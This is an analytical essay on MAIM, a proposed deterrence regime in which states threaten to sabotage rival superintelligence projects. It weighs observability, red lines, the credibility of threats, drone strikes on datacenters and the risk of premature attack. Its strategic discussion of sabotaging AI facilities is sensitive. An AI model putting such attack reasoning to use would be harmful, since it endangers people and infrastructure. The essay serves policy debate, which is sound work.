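"Superintelligence Strategy" could make strikes on datacenters more likely without calling for them. It recommends that governments spy on rival AI projects, prepare to disable them, and leave their own largest sites exposed to attack. Nobody attacks if the resulting standoff is stable, but if it is unstable, each side has weapons ready and a reason to use them early.

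*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists what a government needs in order to deter a rival. There must be a red line that the rival can't avoid crossing on the way to the forbidden goal. The government must be able to explain the line beforehand and detect when the rival crosses it. The rival must believe that the government can carry out its threat and is willing to. The threatened loss must outweigh the gain the rival hopes for, and the rival's leaders must care about that comparison. Abecassis finds MAIM weak on most of these points.

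### Seeing the rival's project

Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the things spies can most easily count, such as chips, datacenters and computing power, are poor guides to a rival's progress because a better algorithm or model design may matter just as much. His example is DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model whose low cost surprised American officials in January 2025. He also expects progress to come in bursts and to be spread across many labs.

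He worries that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and trigger a sabotage plan when China was only preparing a national cloud service. They might also miss a new model design and learn of it only after China had superintelligence.

False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and that an agency judges any project correctly 90% of the time. It would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be wrong. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever dangerous projects are rare. A government that thought a missed bid would be fatal might attack anyway.

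Evidence from December 2026 supports Arnold's doubts about datacenters. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published internal data on model training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he wrote that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records. He credited rapid algorithmic progress. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing power involved. Anthropic now wants regulators to lower their threshold for large developers' models to 10²⁵ operations.

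In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user called this "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on checking computing power. Another user concluded that secret projects would be easier than people had assumed. A third, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the statement covers only most of the year's models, so the strongest ones may have needed more computing power.

But training one model is only part of an AI company's work. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that hardware serves customers, but some runs experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once growth in this research computing is counted, AI itself explains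 less than half of the company's recent speed-up, not 80%. An intelligence recursion would also need such hardware to run thousands of AI researchers and their experiments. Satellites would therefore probably still find the building, but its size would be weaker evidence of what was happening inside.

Even people with access to an AI lab can struggle to tell how much AI is speeding up its research. METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, examined this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to put it together. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A foreign intelligence agency would normally have less evidence than METR had.

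Hendrycks and Khoja rely on inspections to give states a better view of AI projects, and on the threat of sabotage to secure those inspections. MIRI's essay calls this circular, because a government would need to see a project before it could make a credible threat, and would need the threat before it was allowed to look. The plan isn't entirely circular, since spying gives governments a partial view and security at most labs is poor. But governments would have to start making threats while their information was still bad and false alarms were most likely.

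### Red lines and time

The paper's main red line is an intelligence recursion. Abecassis thinks responding at that point would be about as late as possible, and notes that some people expect a recursion to move too fast for a rival to identify it and react. Hendrycks and Khoja take him to mean days or weeks, and reply that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time. If that proved too optimistic, they say, inspections could support earlier red lines with wider margins.

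Nobody has observed a recursion, so this dispute rests on forecasts. The answer would strongly affect a government's choice of weapon. A government with a year to respond could try covert sabotage, see whether it worked, and negotiate, while one with two weeks might immediately use whatever it thought most certain to succeed.

Abecassis also warns of "salami slicing", in which a developer automates a little more research at a time and no single step seems to justify an attack. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes something like this. The company says its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and that it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It also says AI cannot yet design its own successor without people. A rival government would have to decide at what point between today's partial automation and full automation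 an attack was justified.

AI companies disagree about how to measure that point in their own labs. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. Kaplan replied that later training can improve a model without changing its loss. Radar Digital reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Anthropic would prefer to combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building new ones. Outside evaluators would have access to the labs. These measures would make a better red line than the size of a datacenter, but a rival could use them only if the lab cooperated.

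Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. Oscar Delaney similarly argues in his article for IAPS that uncertainty restrains Russia, which doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft.

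These examples show that a vague threat can deter, but they involve events that are hard to miss, such as a blackout or a jet crossing a border. The automation of research is gradual and may include no event that obvious. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if talks failed to make the limits clear, states could use early, mild sabotage to signal to a rival that it had gone too far. In that case the threat would not have prevented attacks, although small attacks might still prevent larger ones.

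### What a rival stands to lose

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue that even a credible threat of sabotage might fail to deter a state from pursuing its AI program, because the state loses the program whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, the three write that the two outcomes have "essentially the same costs", which would give the state little reason to stop.

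Suppose a state gains V if its attempt succeeds, loses C if the attempt is sabotaged, and gets zero if it holds back. If the chance of sabotage is p, going ahead is worth (1 − p)V − pC on average. The state is deterred only if this is negative, which means p must be greater than V/(V + C).

If success is worth 100 and failure means a loss (C) of 10, the chance of sabotage must exceed about 91% for the threat to deter. If the loss is 100, the chance must exceed 50%. The RAND argument amounts to saying that C is close to zero, in which case only near-certain sabotage would deter. The table values success at 100 in every row. It also relaxes the formula's assumptions that sabotage ends the project and that holding back is worth nothing.

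| Result if sabotaged | Result of holding back | Chance of sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Loses 10 | 0 | More than 91% |
| Loses 100 | 0 | More than 50% |
| Loses nothing extra | 0 | No chance is high enough |
| Gains 40, because sabotage only delays the project | 0 | No chance is high enough |
| Loses 10 | Gains 50 from peaceful AI and shared restraint | More than 45% |
| Loses 10 | Loses 10, because a rival pulls ahead | No chance is high enough |

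The row on delay reflects one of Abecassis's main objections. He doubts that sabotage can stop a determined state, because developers can restore a saved copy of a model and an attack is unlikely to reach all of a project's scattered hardware. He notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed the projects and never halted them. He acknowledges that the sample is small.

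A government could try to make failure more damaging by threatening things other than the AI project. Abecassis thinks MAIM probably wouldn't work without such threats, but that they would carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. It is safer to give states more reason to hold back, by ensuring they can still profit from ordinary AI and can check that their rivals are holding back too. The paper's inspection proposals help most with that checking.

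Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow a state that goes ahead and might steer it toward safer methods. They add that escalating in steps would show that state how strongly others objected. They doubt that a state expecting such a response would pursue dominance at all costs.

This is a reasonable defense of MAIM as a way to slow a race. It is a weaker defense against the charge that MAIM would lead to attacks, because other states would keep sabotaging a state that continued despite the threat.

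### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare AI sabotage with nuclear retaliation. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, its source is usually clear, and the victim can expect to have enough weapons left for a devastating reply. But a dangerous AI project may be hidden, its saboteur may be hard to identify, and its owner may rebuild or move the work elsewhere.

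Hendrycks and Khoja object that MAIM should not be judged by the standards of retaliation. Under MAIM, nobody has to work out who attacked whom, and fear of sabotage can discourage a developer even if it would never learn who was responsible. This answers the point about attribution fairly well.

It does less to answer another of Wildeford and Delaney's points, that a state can also deter sabotage. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might fear the risk of nuclear war more than the risk of American dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of American threat as evidence that vague red lines work. But if such a threat protects the power grid, it might also protect American datacenters, and China's threat to sabotage them would then be much weaker.

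Wildeford and Delaney also note that governments treat AI training as normal business and missile strikes on datacenters as well outside acceptable conduct. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials understand the stakes. They point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

Zvi Mowshowitz sees a central danger in a threat that is real but not believed. For deterrence to work, each side would have to be confident that the other took superintelligence seriously, would try to stop it, and would either succeed or start a full-scale war. He cites North Korea, which gambled correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons. A state that made the same gamble about AI and lost would be attacked, even though both governments might have preferred to avoid it. The escalation ladder is meant to reduce this risk, since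 a rival that ignored a warning might take a cyberattack seriously before anyone considered missiles.

Attacks become harder to carry out as they escalate. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Iran's attacks on Amazon datacenters show that at least individual sites are vulnerable. Drones hit facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, and in September Amazon said it could not restart several of them, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that the damage had effectively taken Amazon's whole Bahrain region offline and permanently destroyed data in one of its three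 UAE zones. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran also claimed in July to have destroyed the company's main Bahrain hub with cruise missiles.

So a physical attack can disable a datacenter for at least six months. But Iran struck during an ongoing war, and its strikes don't show whether bombing a datacenter in peacetime would start a war. The sites were also in small Gulf states, not on the territory of a nuclear power, and Amazon has many others. A campaign against an American or Chinese superintelligence project would be much larger and more dangerous.

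In his article for IAPS, Delaney estimated the probability of each step in the sequence, taking China as the saboteur. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gave a 60% chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%, his personal estimate of the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by six months or more.

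The 25% scenario is not a peaceful one, because Delaney's second step requires effective attacks by China. The first two steps together have a probability of 42%, which leaves about 17% for a future in which China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. His figures are guesses, but under them sabotage is more likely to happen than to make the other side stop. He does say that the United States might choose not to race, or not to race visibly, if it expected this outcome.

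### Attacking too soon

The RAND authors fear that poor intelligence would lead to premature attacks. Each side would grow more suspicious of the other, unsure when the dangerous moment had arrived, and the result could be what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that waiting is even more dangerous because a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked might be able to block the attack.

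Arnold describes how this could escalate. Leaders in one country fear that their rival will attack if it thinks they are close to superintelligence, so they consider attacking first. The rival's leaders can reason the same way, which gives them a further reason to hurry.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that these dangers are real but say they exist in any race to superintelligence. Poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would push frightened states toward early attacks even if no one had proposed MAIM. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. In their view, the danger already exists, and MAIM adds warnings, agreed steps and inspections.

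They are right that the paper did not create the fear. A government that believed a rival was about to dominate it would consider sabotage even without the paper. But MAIM, unlike other plans, deliberately keeps AI projects vulnerable so that a first strike would work. Mazarr argues that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first.

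Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. They would keep watching each other closely and try not to fall far behind, and they would hide, disperse and harden their AI systems to protect them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to prevent conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. A nervous government has less reason to attack if the attack would achieve little.

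This alternative depends on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no country gains a sudden, decisive lead. If he is wrong, a promise not to attack would require a government to do nothing while a rival gained the power to dominate it, and few would keep it. Hendrycks and Khoja also warn that a secretive, heavily defended race would cause panic. Protecting datacenters takes time, and a rival that could see the work might attack before it was finished.
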